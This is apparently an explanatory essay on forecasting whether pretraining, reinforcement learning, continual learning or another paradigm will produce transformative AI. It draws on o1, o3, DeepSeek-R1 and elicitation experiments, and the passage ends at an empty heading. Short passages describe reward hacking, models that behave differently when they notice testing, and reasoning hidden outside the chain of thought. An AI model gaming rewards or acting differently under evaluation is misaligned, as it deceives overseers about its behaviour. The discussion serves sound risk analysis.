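# Forecasting which training paradigm will produce transformative AI after the shift to reasoning models

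## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the shift of 2024–2025

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Most forecasts of it are about when it will arrive. Since 2024, forecasters have also had to ask which training paradigm will produce it, meaning which kind of training will give it most of its abilities. Two kinds matter most for today's language models. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Reinforcement learning (RL) has a model attempt tasks and adjusts it to make highly scored attempts more likely. Through 2023, the leading developers made progress mainly by enlarging their pretraining runs. In 2024 and 2025, they moved much of their effort into RL.

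### Pretraining

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model receives the start of a passage, such as "The ice on the lake was too", and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It might give "thin" 60% and "thick" 10%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. If the next token in the passage is "thin", the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise that 60% slightly. This process repeats for each token in a very large body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next.

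Predicting the next word well takes more than grammar. A model that had learned only grammar would rate "green" about as highly as "thin". To do better, it must have learned something about how ice, weight and walking are related, and to predict the next line of a proof, it must have learned something about mathematics. A model that has been pretrained but not trained further is called a base model.

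Researchers score a base model by its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, averaged over text it has not seen, and lower is better. If the model gave "thin" a probability of 60% and "they" only 20%, the losses on those tokens are 0.51 and 1.61. They average 1.06, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.9, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely tokens. The loss can never reach zero, because the writer could just as well have written "we" instead of "they". Nobody knows how low it can go, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes in OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

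Loss falls fairly regularly as developers add parameters, data and computation (counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations). These regularities, called "scaling laws", let developers use small training runs to predict the loss of a much larger one. Loss is also a decent guide to ability. Du et al. (2024) found that models of different sizes performed alike on a range of tasks when their losses matched, provided they shared the same data, tokenization and architecture. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until loss dropped below a threshold, and then they improved. So a developer can forecast the next model's loss with some confidence and still not know what the model will be able to do.

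### Reinforcement learning on one maths problem

A base model continues documents and needs further training to become an assistant. According to Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), every lab used much the same recipe at the start of 2025: pretraining, then fine-tuning on example answers, then RL from human feedback. In that last stage, the score typically comes from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. Reasoning models depend on a different kind of score, the verifiable reward, which a program can compute reliably, for example by checking whether a final answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests.

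The Chinese developer DeepSeek described the procedure in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A single problem is enough to illustrate it, such as finding the sum of all the multiples of 7 between 1 and 100. The answer is 735.

The software first samples 16 rollouts from the model. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the scored result. They differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. One rollout lists the fourteen multiples and adds them up. Another rewrites the sum as 7 × (1 + 2 + … + 14). A third stops at 91 and gets 637.

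A program then looks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and compares it with 735. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest scheme, in which a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. DeepSeek also rewarded the right format. The program doesn't check the working, so a rollout in which two errors cancel out earns the same reward as one without errors.

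If four of the 16 rollouts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. DeepSeek's method subtracts that average from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43. Each correct rollout then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in correct rollouts more likely and those in wrong rollouts less likely, in proportion to these scores. The formula also limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probabilities, and penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model. On the next problem of this kind, perhaps five rollouts in 16 succeed.

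If only one rollout in 16 is right, its score rises to +3.87, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. If none is right, every rollout's reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some methods discard such problems. This kind of RL therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally.

DeepSeek ran the loop for 10,400 steps on 32 questions at a time, with multiple rollouts per question, for a total of more than five million rollouts. It started from a base model without first training it on example answers. During training, the rollouts grew much longer and increasingly included checking and backtracking, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through RL to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

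### Inference scaling

Developers can also get better results without changing the parameters by letting a finished model use more computation on each question, which is called inference scaling. The model can write a longer chain of thought or answer the question many times. In the example above, if the twelve wrong rollouts scatter across different numbers, choosing the most common of the 16 answers gives 735.

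OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the first reasoning model, o1, illustrates the size of the effect. On a hard competition for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 attempts.

A developer pays for training once and every later answer benefits, whereas extra inference must be paid for again on each question and does not change the model. A score that took 1,000 attempts per problem therefore shows what a model can do at that level of spending, which matters when a forecast relies on a headline result.

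In practice, RL and inference scaling arrived together. The research group Epoch AI pointed out in an early primer on reasoning models that the original GPT-4 gained little from instructions to think for longer. Long chains of thought became useful only with RL. Inference scaling also helps RL, because a chain of thought that ends in a verified answer can become training data for the next model.

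### From larger runs to longer RL

For years, labs improved their language models with bigger pretraining runs. In OpenAI's account, GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, could use a chain of thought productively. Each had a lower loss than the one before. Many people then expected a much larger and dramatically better GPT-5 within a couple of years, according to *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a December 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI.

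The turning point was September 2024, when OpenAI finished an initial round of training on a very large new model, called Orion internally, and released a preview of o1 on the 12th.

Bloomberg reported in November 2024, in a story that NDTV also ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, that OpenAI's Orion model had missed the company's targets and did poorly on unfamiliar coding questions, partly because there was too little coding data to train on. Bloomberg's sources described similar trouble with Google's next Gemini model and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, which improved on its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, a remark that Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* also reported. Anthropic's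 chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still betting that the scaling laws would hold, though he called them "empirical regularities" and said he was not certain.

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis disputed the story, writing that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data and reward signals for a smaller model. Understanding AI reasonably replied that both accounts could be true, because a lab with a dramatically better large model would have found buyers at a high price; OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for the strongest version of o1. OpenAI eventually released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

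Two years later, the reports seem right about those particular runs but misleading about what pretraining could still achieve. When OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, read them as showing little pretraining progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, and then steep improvement from GPT-5.3 onward. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI scaling, suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out. However, the losses Anthropic published on December 4 also fall faster in 2026.

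Larger training runs cannot fully explain the acceleration. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and better algorithms made up much of the difference. OpenAI credits its own acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing.

Meanwhile, RL had filled the gap that the disappointing runs left. OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and OpenAI's o3 in April. That spring Sholto Douglas, who worked on scaling RL at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that RL in language models "has finally worked", but added that the conclusive demonstrations so far were in competitive programming and mathematics. By the end of the year Karpathy had concluded, in a passage that Willison quotes, that RL on verifiable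 rewards offered so much ability per dollar that it had taken up computation meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size in 2025, but their RL runs got much longer.

The trend continued into 2026. An executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers including Google DeepMind and Meta, said that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). These figures show what developers were buying from one outside supplier, not how they divided their own computation between pretraining and RL.

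Measured AI capabilities also improved faster over the same period. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The timing does not quite fit the explanation that reasoning training caused the speed-up, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break in the trend at April 2024, five months before the o1 preview.

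### Why a risk forecaster needs weights

A system may go wrong in different ways depending on whether it got its abilities from predicting text or from earning rewards. In pretraining, a model learns whatever helps to predict its data, including abilities that nobody asked for or thought to test. RL reinforces whatever raises the score, which is only a proxy for what the developer wants. If a program can pass a coding task's tests without solving the problem, rollouts that exploit this flaw get full marks, and training makes them more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking.

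An estimate of the risk from transformative AI therefore needs a paradigm weight for each kind of training, which is the probability that this kind will produce transformative AI. Forecasters who expect transformative AI to come mainly from RL should worry more about systems that pursue scores, while those who expect it to come mainly from pretraining should worry more about abilities that emerge without warning and reasoning that never appears in a readable chain of thought.

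The two leading American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, disagree about which of these is worse. OpenAI proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, because it argues that surprising abilities come mainly from lower loss and that current ways of auditing a model's alignment will degrade as loss falls. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it does not depend on the RL stage at all. Kaplan's safety argument is that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a flaw in the rewards of even one can amplify misaligned behaviour under heavy optimisation. Among four recent Claude models that entered post-training together, those with larger base models did better in automated alignment audits, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest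 to 2.67 for the largest. The fullest account of the safety argument outside Kaplan's post is in Chinese, in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Four models are a small sample, and Kaplan acknowledges that the largest also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have inflated its score. Kaplan also accepts OpenAI's point that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning outside the chain of thought. Kaplan still considers capping only pretraining the riskier option, because labs would respond by applying more RL to smaller base models.

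## Defining the candidate paradigms and setting starting weights

A paradigm weight is worth debating only if people who disagree about it could later examine the same system and agree on who was right. "Will RL produce transformative AI?" fails that test because every leading model now goes through both pretraining and RL. A better question should specify an event, a deadline, the candidates and a rule for hybrids. One example is, "If an AI system that can replace the best human AI researchers exists by the end of 2040, which kind of training gave the first such system its decisive abilities?"

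The event being forecast needs a careful definition because many published forecasts are about other events. Some are about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), and others are about superintelligence, which would far exceed people. A commenter on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?* objected that people will build an AGI, which will then build the superintelligence with an architecture that nobody can now guess. Someone who agrees could consistently give today's methods a high weight for the first automated AI researcher and a low one for the first superintelligence.

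### Four candidates

- A: Pretraining supplies nearly all the ability. RL only elicits it, which means bringing out what the base model could already do.
- B: Pretraining comes first, and RL on tasks with verifiable rewards then adds abilities that the base model lacked.
- C: A language model also learns lastingly from its own deployment, or from tasks whose answers no program can check, and would fall short without that learning.
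- D: The system does not depend on a pretrained language model.

The border between A and B is the hardest to draw, because RL can only reinforce things that the model already does now and then. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point to a mathematical result that shows why. Suppose RL maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model, and β is the strength of that penalty. Once training has converged, the probability of each response is proportional to

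(its probability under the base model) × e^(reward/β).

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If β is 0.25, that factor is about 55. A base model that solves a problem once in 16 attempts has odds of 1 to 15, and training raises them to about 55 to 15, which is a success rate of 78%.

The formula doesn't specify when amplifying an ability becomes creating one. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in theory it can already produce a proof that it would write once in a trillion attempts. In practice, RL would never sample that proof and so could not reinforce it, unless the model first learned the intermediate steps from easier problems. The boundary therefore has to be a number of attempts. For example, a forecaster might decide that RL merely elicited an ability if the base model,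 with a good prompt, shows it within 1,000 attempts. That number is arbitrary, but it is much better to choose it before seeing the results.

B and C also overlap. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes an imaginary company that trains a single model, Alex, by RL on many kinds of tasks. Some have checkable results, such as games and code that must compile. Others do not, such as giving business advice, where Alex's reward depends partly on how promising the advice sounds to people and partly on what happens when they follow it. A real training run could easily mix B and C in this way.

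One way to sort such cases is to imagine removing a part of the training and asking whether the system would still be transformative:

1. If it would be without a pretrained language model, it belongs to D.
2. If not, and it would fall short without lasting learning or uncheckable tasks, it belongs to C.
3. If neither applies, and it would fall short without RL on checkable tasks, it belongs to B.
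4. Everything else belongs to A.

Each system then belongs to exactly one category. Human feedback that only makes a chatbot more polite does not move it from A to C. A larger system that needs a language model as one of its parts does not count as D. The pseudonymous writer Gwern expected systems like this after GPT-3, and *Scaling hypothesis* describes large models trained on raw data becoming vital components that developers plug into other systems to supply an understanding of the world.

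The order of the questions affects the weights. A system that needs both large-scale RL and continual learning counts as C here, although many people would call it a success for RL. Anyone comparing two forecasts should check that both treat this case the same way.

### Three rules for classifying a hybrid

The removal test is one version of a broader rule that classifies a system by which training stage produced the ability that matters. Two simpler rules instead use each stage's share of the training compute or its share of the capability gain. GPT-4.5 and o3 are a good test of these rules because OpenAI released them two months apart and focused on pretraining for GPT-4.5 and on RL for o3. Neither model is transformative, but the rules should at least be able to classify them.

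Compute is the easiest criterion to define. It assigns a model to whichever training stage used more FLOP. GPT-4.5 counts as a pretraining model, and o3 probably does too. OpenAI has not published the split, but RL probably still used less compute than pretraining in early 2025. Hubinger and colleagues argued that most capabilities come from pretraining, noting that it used the vast majority of the compute. That inference is weak because a stage that uses little compute can still determine whether a model can do a job. The rule would also reclassify models once RL passed half of the total compute, even if their abilities had not changed. And if a developer pretrains its next model on solutions that an earlier model found through RL, the rule attributes those solutions to pretraining.

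Measuring how much capability each paradigm adds is closer to what a forecaster wants to know, but the result depends on the baseline. In an invented example, an untrained network scores 0 on a 100-point test, the developer's previous model 35, the new base model 40, and the finished model 80. Pretraining and RL each add 40 points if the baseline is the untrained network, but if it is the previous model, pretraining adds 5 points and RL adds 40, or 89% of the gain.

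A deeper problem with such shares is that the two stages depend on each other. An untrained network would learn nothing from RL on hard problems. In the example, removing pretraining therefore lowers the score by all 80 points, while removing RL lowers it by 40. Those losses add up to 120 points, more than the 80 the model scored. A forecaster can still report shares, but must first choose a convention for splitting the credit, and that choice will affect the result.

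The remaining rule is to pick a particular ability and identify which training stage took it from absent to usable. For example, o3 got its ability to work through a long problem and catch its own mistakes mainly from RL, but it got its broad knowledge of the world from pretraining, as GPT-4.5 did.

| Rule | GPT-4.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of training compute | Pretraining | Probably pretraining |
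| Larger share of the gain over the developer's earlier models without reasoning training | Pretraining | RL |
| Stage that produced long, self-correcting reasoning | Neither, as it has little of this ability | RL |
| Stage that produced broad knowledge | Pretraining | Pretraining |

GPT-4.5 is easy to classify, but o3 is not, because two people could agree on every fact about o3 and still disagree about whether it belongs under A or B.

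The rule about the decisive ability is the best of the three for estimating risk, though it is the hardest to apply. The risk depends on how fine-tuning changes the base model, and the amount of compute spent on fine-tuning does not settle that. Hubinger and colleagues describe two possibilities. Fine-tuning might select one kind of prediction, so that the model in effect continues to predict what a helpful expert would write. Or it might turn the model into something that no longer works as a predictor, perhaps an agent that pursues reward. Their proposals for using such models safely apply only in the first case, which they considered plausible but uncertain for RL from human feedback.

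The rule requires the forecaster to name the ability in advance. For the example question, a reasonable choice is the ability to carry out a research project over weeks, including deciding what to try next. Measured gains over the base model are then evidence about where that ability came from, but not the definition.

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* uses similar rules to settle bets. A transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, uses a mechanism called attention to let tokens influence one another. If a network combines attention with other mechanisms, it counts as a transformer only if attention accounts for more than half of its parameters. If a system consists of several models, the market's creator judges it by the one that does most of the reasoning and planning. When public information doesn't settle the question, the creator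 relies on the developer's description. Doing the same for paradigm weights would be risky, since developers have commercial reasons to describe a model as new.

### What forecasters expected before September 2024

Hubinger and colleagues came closest to predicting A. In early 2023 they thought it "at least quite plausible" that the first human-level AGI would be some kind of predictive model, similar in structure to the language models of the day. They guessed that fine-tuning mostly targeted abilities the model already had. They gave no probability, and they said their expectations would no longer apply if a new paradigm displaced pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

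Cotra's story about Alex is closer to B, with a good deal of C mixed in. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer, and then goes through RL on human and automated rewards. Cotra called this a simplified scenario and said it was not the most likely one. In the scenario Cotra thought more likely, the systems at the time of transformative AI would have built up many years of training through the experience of deployed predecessors, and most of their further training would be "learning from doing", which is C. Cotra gave no probability for either route. The essay puts the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%, but that number covers every route.

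*Will scaling work*, an essay from about eight months after GPT-4's release, made a more direct argument for B that holds up well. It argued that RL becomes much more feasible once a base model gets the right answer at least some of the time. Labs had only just reached that level, so the lack of public successes with self-play or synthetic data was weak evidence against the approach.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, is the clearest example of someone who expected D. Byrnes had argued for years that safety work should prepare for "brain-like AGI", meaning systems whose learning algorithms share the key ingredients of the human brain's. Byrnes later restated this more bluntly in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicting that superintelligence will come from a very different paradigm, not from scaled-up language models. Byrnes thinks that probably more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance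 disagree, but this is one person's impression and should not be weighted like a survey result. Byrnes also observes that many of these people readily accept that important changes in method are possible, then answer every other question about the future of AI as if they expected none. Any weight they give C or D then has no effect on their risk estimates.

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that sceptics of scaling also disagree about whether the fault lies in the models' architecture or in how developers train them. The second diagnosis could lead to C as easily as to D.

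Numerical estimates are scarce. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, an interview from before the era of large language models, the safety researcher gave a 10–20% chance that AGI would be only a small step from the techniques of the time, and about a 50% chance that researchers at the time would find it easy to understand. He saw serious roadblocks, including memory and the amount of data that learning required. His 10–20% refers to a small step from the techniques of that time, which were much further from o1 than GPT-4 was, so it shouldn't be read as a weight for A and B together.

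The largest group of forecasters answered a much coarser question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* asked only whether AGI would come from neural networks with many layers. By October 2024, 267 people had answered, with a median of 95% and a mean of 84.8%. The mean was lower because a sizeable group had more doubts. If the upper half of the answers lay between 95% and 100%, the lower half must have averaged only 70–75%. The o1 preview had come out just before, but it could hardly have changed these figures, because reasoning models are deep learning too. A month later the mean was 85.1%.

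A, B and C all use deep learning, so their combined weight cannot exceed the probability of deep learning. Taken at face value, the median leaves at least 5% for D and the mean at least 15%. D's weight could be higher because D also includes some deep learning systems, such as a neural network that learned everything by RL in a simulated world, without any text.

### Turning expectations into weights

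Starting weights should reflect what a well-informed person could have believed in August 2024, which is hard to judge now that we know how well RL went. If the starting weights already reflect o1's success, updating on o1 afterwards counts the same evidence twice.

The weights are easiest to set by working down the removal test one split at a time. The numbers here are only illustrative. D gets 20%, a little above the minimum implied by the Metaculus mean, because D also includes some deep learning. That leaves 80% for systems that depend on a pretrained language model. If 35% of those would also need lasting learning or uncheckable tasks, which is in line with Cotra's expectation but leaves plenty of room for it to be wrong, C gets 28%. A and B split the remaining 52% evenly, because Hubinger and colleagues had a reasonable case that fine-tuning only targets existing abilities and there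 was little public evidence either way. Rounded to the nearest five, the weights are 25% for A, 25% for B, 30% for C and 20% for D.

Splitting in this way guarantees that the weights sum to one, whereas asking about each candidate separately does not. A forecaster might say that there is a 60% chance that more pretraining could produce transformative AI, 50% that RL could, 40% that continual learning could and 20% that something else could. These can be valid estimates even though they add up to 170%, because several approaches could work. They can't be used as weights, because only one system will be first. Dividing each by 1.7 would make them sum to one, but it assumes that the overlaps are spread evenly, which there is no reason to believe. It's better to decide which candidate gets the cases that fit more than one. Gleave's two numbers overlap in the same way, since an AGI only a small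 step from current techniques would presumably also be easy for current researchers to understand.

Prediction markets often mix up these questions. Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* was at 60% in February 2025. The market on whether the first superintelligence will be a language model was at 39% that December, and the one on transformers was at 44% in February 2026. Manifold's *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs)*, on whether tweaks will lead to AGI, was at 19% in May 2026. The lower figures in the later markets mostly reflect differences in wording rather than waning confidence in language models.

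The 60% is the probability that a language model that is also an AGI could exist, given all the world's computing power at the time the market opened. Someone who expects D to reach AGI first can therefore consistently bet on yes. The transformer market is about architecture rather than training, so a language model with a different design would count against it, while a transformer that never saw any text could count in its favour. When a commenter asked whether a system with explicit goals and memories would still qualify, the Manifold market's creator replied that additions are fine as long as the core of the solution is still a language model, which would put much of C on the yes side.

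The prices are also fragile. In the 60% market, a single bet of 500 units of play money once moved the price from 40% to 65%. Its creator also warned of two biases. Traders who expect AGI to be fatal would have little use for winnings if language models produced it, while traders who don't expect this may favour yes because it would pay out sooner. All four prices also date from after the shift to reasoning models, so none of these markets can supply starting weights.

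Deadlines can distort forecasts even when the categories are clearly defined. Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* resolves to no if there is no evidence of this by 2100. Someone who is 80% sure of the architecture, but only 70% sure that a robotic AGI will arrive by then, should therefore put the probability of yes at 56%. In the market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer, the creator cancels all bets if no AGI has arrived by 2049, so traders can ignore that possibility. Paradigm weights should likewise be conditional on transformative AI arriving by a stated date.

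The expected arrival date also changes the weights. Cotra thought that the sooner transformative AI came, the more likely it was to come from something like Alex's training, since there would be less time for anything else. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050, so a quarter of the probability of arrival by 2050 falls before 2030. As another illustration, a forecaster might give C a weight of 20% if transformative AI arrives by 2030 and 45% if it arrives between 2030 and 2050. With Cotra's dates, C's overall weight is 39%. If the forecaster later puts half of the probability of arrival by 2050 before 2030, that weight drops to about 33%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about continual learning.

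## Updating on o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1

The starting weights date from August 2024. Within eight months, the releases of o1, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 gave forecasters reason to revise those weights. They showed that RL on checkable tasks can greatly improve a language model, but not how it does so. The releases favour B if RL taught the models things that their base models could not do, and A if it made rare successes common, because most of the credit would then belong to pretraining.

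### o1 and o3

OpenAI published o1's scores next to those of GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training.

| Test, one attempt per question | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics for high-school students) | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
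| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 88% | 92% | 91% |

The biggest gains came on problems that take many steps to solve. On science questions, scores rose by 33 points in physics but only 8 in biology, which suggests that RL improved the models' step-by-step reasoning more than their knowledge. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. ARC Prize found only modest scores on ARC-AGI, its benchmark of abstract visual puzzles.

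Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in early 2025, concluded that RL works on language models and would work best where a program can easily check answers and the pretraining data cover the subject. He gave a 60% chance that AI would be better than top human mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027, which looks cautious given AI's progress in mathematics since then. But he expected AI that can reliably do office work on a computer to take significantly longer. On this view, o1 was strong evidence that RL can produce a mathematician, but much weaker evidence that it can produce a system that runs a research project for weeks.

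For o3, OpenAI (2025) increased training compute by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains. Epoch AI thinks this factor almost certainly refers to RL compute alone. On OpenAI's chart, an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute solved about a quarter of the AIME problems, which would be very unlikely if that compute included pretraining.

o1 and o3 also scored higher than GPT-4o on other measures. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scores 129, o1 142 and o3 147. GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI scaled up pretraining instead, scores 137. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take humans. Its estimates are 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 39 for o1 and 91 for o3.

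None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RL. OpenAI did not say which base model it started from in either announcement, and o3 could also think for longer and use tools such as a Python interpreter. o3's best-known result, a score of 87.5% on ARC-AGI, is especially hard to interpret. The benchmark's creator, François Chollet, called it a genuine breakthrough, but Beebom reports that OpenAI used a high-compute configuration and had trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. For forecasters, o3 added evidence that the gains from RL continued after o1.

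### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek came much closer to isolating RL with R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to an RL run of more than five million rollouts. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the prompt asked for reasoning and then an answer, with no advice on how to reason. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time from 512 questions, split them randomly into 16 batches, and updated the model once on each batch.

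DeepSeek penalized R1-Zero only very slightly for drifting from a reference model (β was 0.001), and replaced that reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 updates. The penalty therefore did little to keep R1-Zero close to its base model.

During RL training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and to 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers was used. Its responses grew to thousands of tokens, and at one point it abruptly began writing "wait" much more often as it reconsidered its work. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. So part of the gain came from inference scaling, which RL had taught the model to use.

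R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples and then ran RL with an extra reward for sticking to one language. A second round of fine-tuning used selected outputs from the model along with examples of other tasks, and a second round of RL also rewarded helpfulness and safety. These stages raised the model's score on a test of following instructions from 47% to 83% and its Codeforces rating from 1,444 to 2,029, but its GPQA score fell from 75.8% to 71.5%. Its AIME score barely changed, at 79.8%, so R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's ability in competition mathematics.

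The 62-point gain from RL alone may be weaker support for B than it looks, because the base model already solved some AIME problems. DeepSeek also acknowledges that its pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concludes that base models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning and that RL unlocks it.

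R1's RL training was also cheap. Epoch AI estimated that it took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, roughly 20% of the cost of pretraining the base model. Details DeepSeek published later suggest this estimate is too high. It assumes about 2 trillion generated tokens, but R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would contain only about 0.2 trillion even if every one reached the length limit. Unless the RL rounds for R1 itself were many times longer than R1-Zero's, the whole phase cost well under $1 million.

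The small amount of compute used for RL doesn't settle the question either. If RL can create abilities with so little compute, developers have enough to create many more. But elicitation should also need little compute, since making an existing behaviour common should take less training than building a new one. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is an extreme case. Its RL stage used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining, yet the model scored well on benchmarks, partly because it had first learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini.

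### Does RL create abilities or elicit them?

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a higher score after RL could mean either that RL created a new capability or that it elicited one the base model already had. To tell which, researchers have to give the base model many attempts at each problem.

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, its pass@1 on that problem is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. RL that only makes rare successes common should raise pass@1 and leave pass@256 about the same, while RL that creates abilities should raise both. To reduce noise,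 the researchers drew n attempts per problem, where n is at least k, and counted the c correct ones. They then calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. This is the probability that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one correct answer.

Yue and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the original models generally caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. In the most detailed run, the researchers used DeepSeek's RL algorithm to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and also tested it on 821 new ones.

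| RL updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL more than quadrupled Qwen2.5-7B's one-attempt accuracy on the training problems but slightly reduced the share it could solve in 256 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, another RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 with repeated attempts, while the base model solved those 19 and four more. In programming, one RL-trained model solved a problem that its starting model had missed, but failed to solve four that the starting model had solved.

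Some of the base models' successes could be lucky guesses, because an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. They found at least one valid solution from the base model for 24 of the 25 such grade-school problems. Guessing also can't explain the coding results, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

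This is good evidence that RL mostly elicited abilities in these models, but weaker evidence about RL in general. The run in the table made 450 updates on 128 questions each, or about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems. DeepSeek made only 1.6 passes through its training questions and generated more than ten times as many rollouts. Between updates 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, so much of the later training was overfitting. Overfitting can't explain the whole result, because the researchers saw the same pattern in models that other teams had trained. But they left open whether a model trained with much more RL would overtake the base model.

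They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, raised pass@k at every k they tested. The small base models could therefore learn more than RL had taught them. But the teacher was R1, so this result doesn't show whether R1's own reasoning came from pretraining or RL.

### Longer, earlier and guided RL

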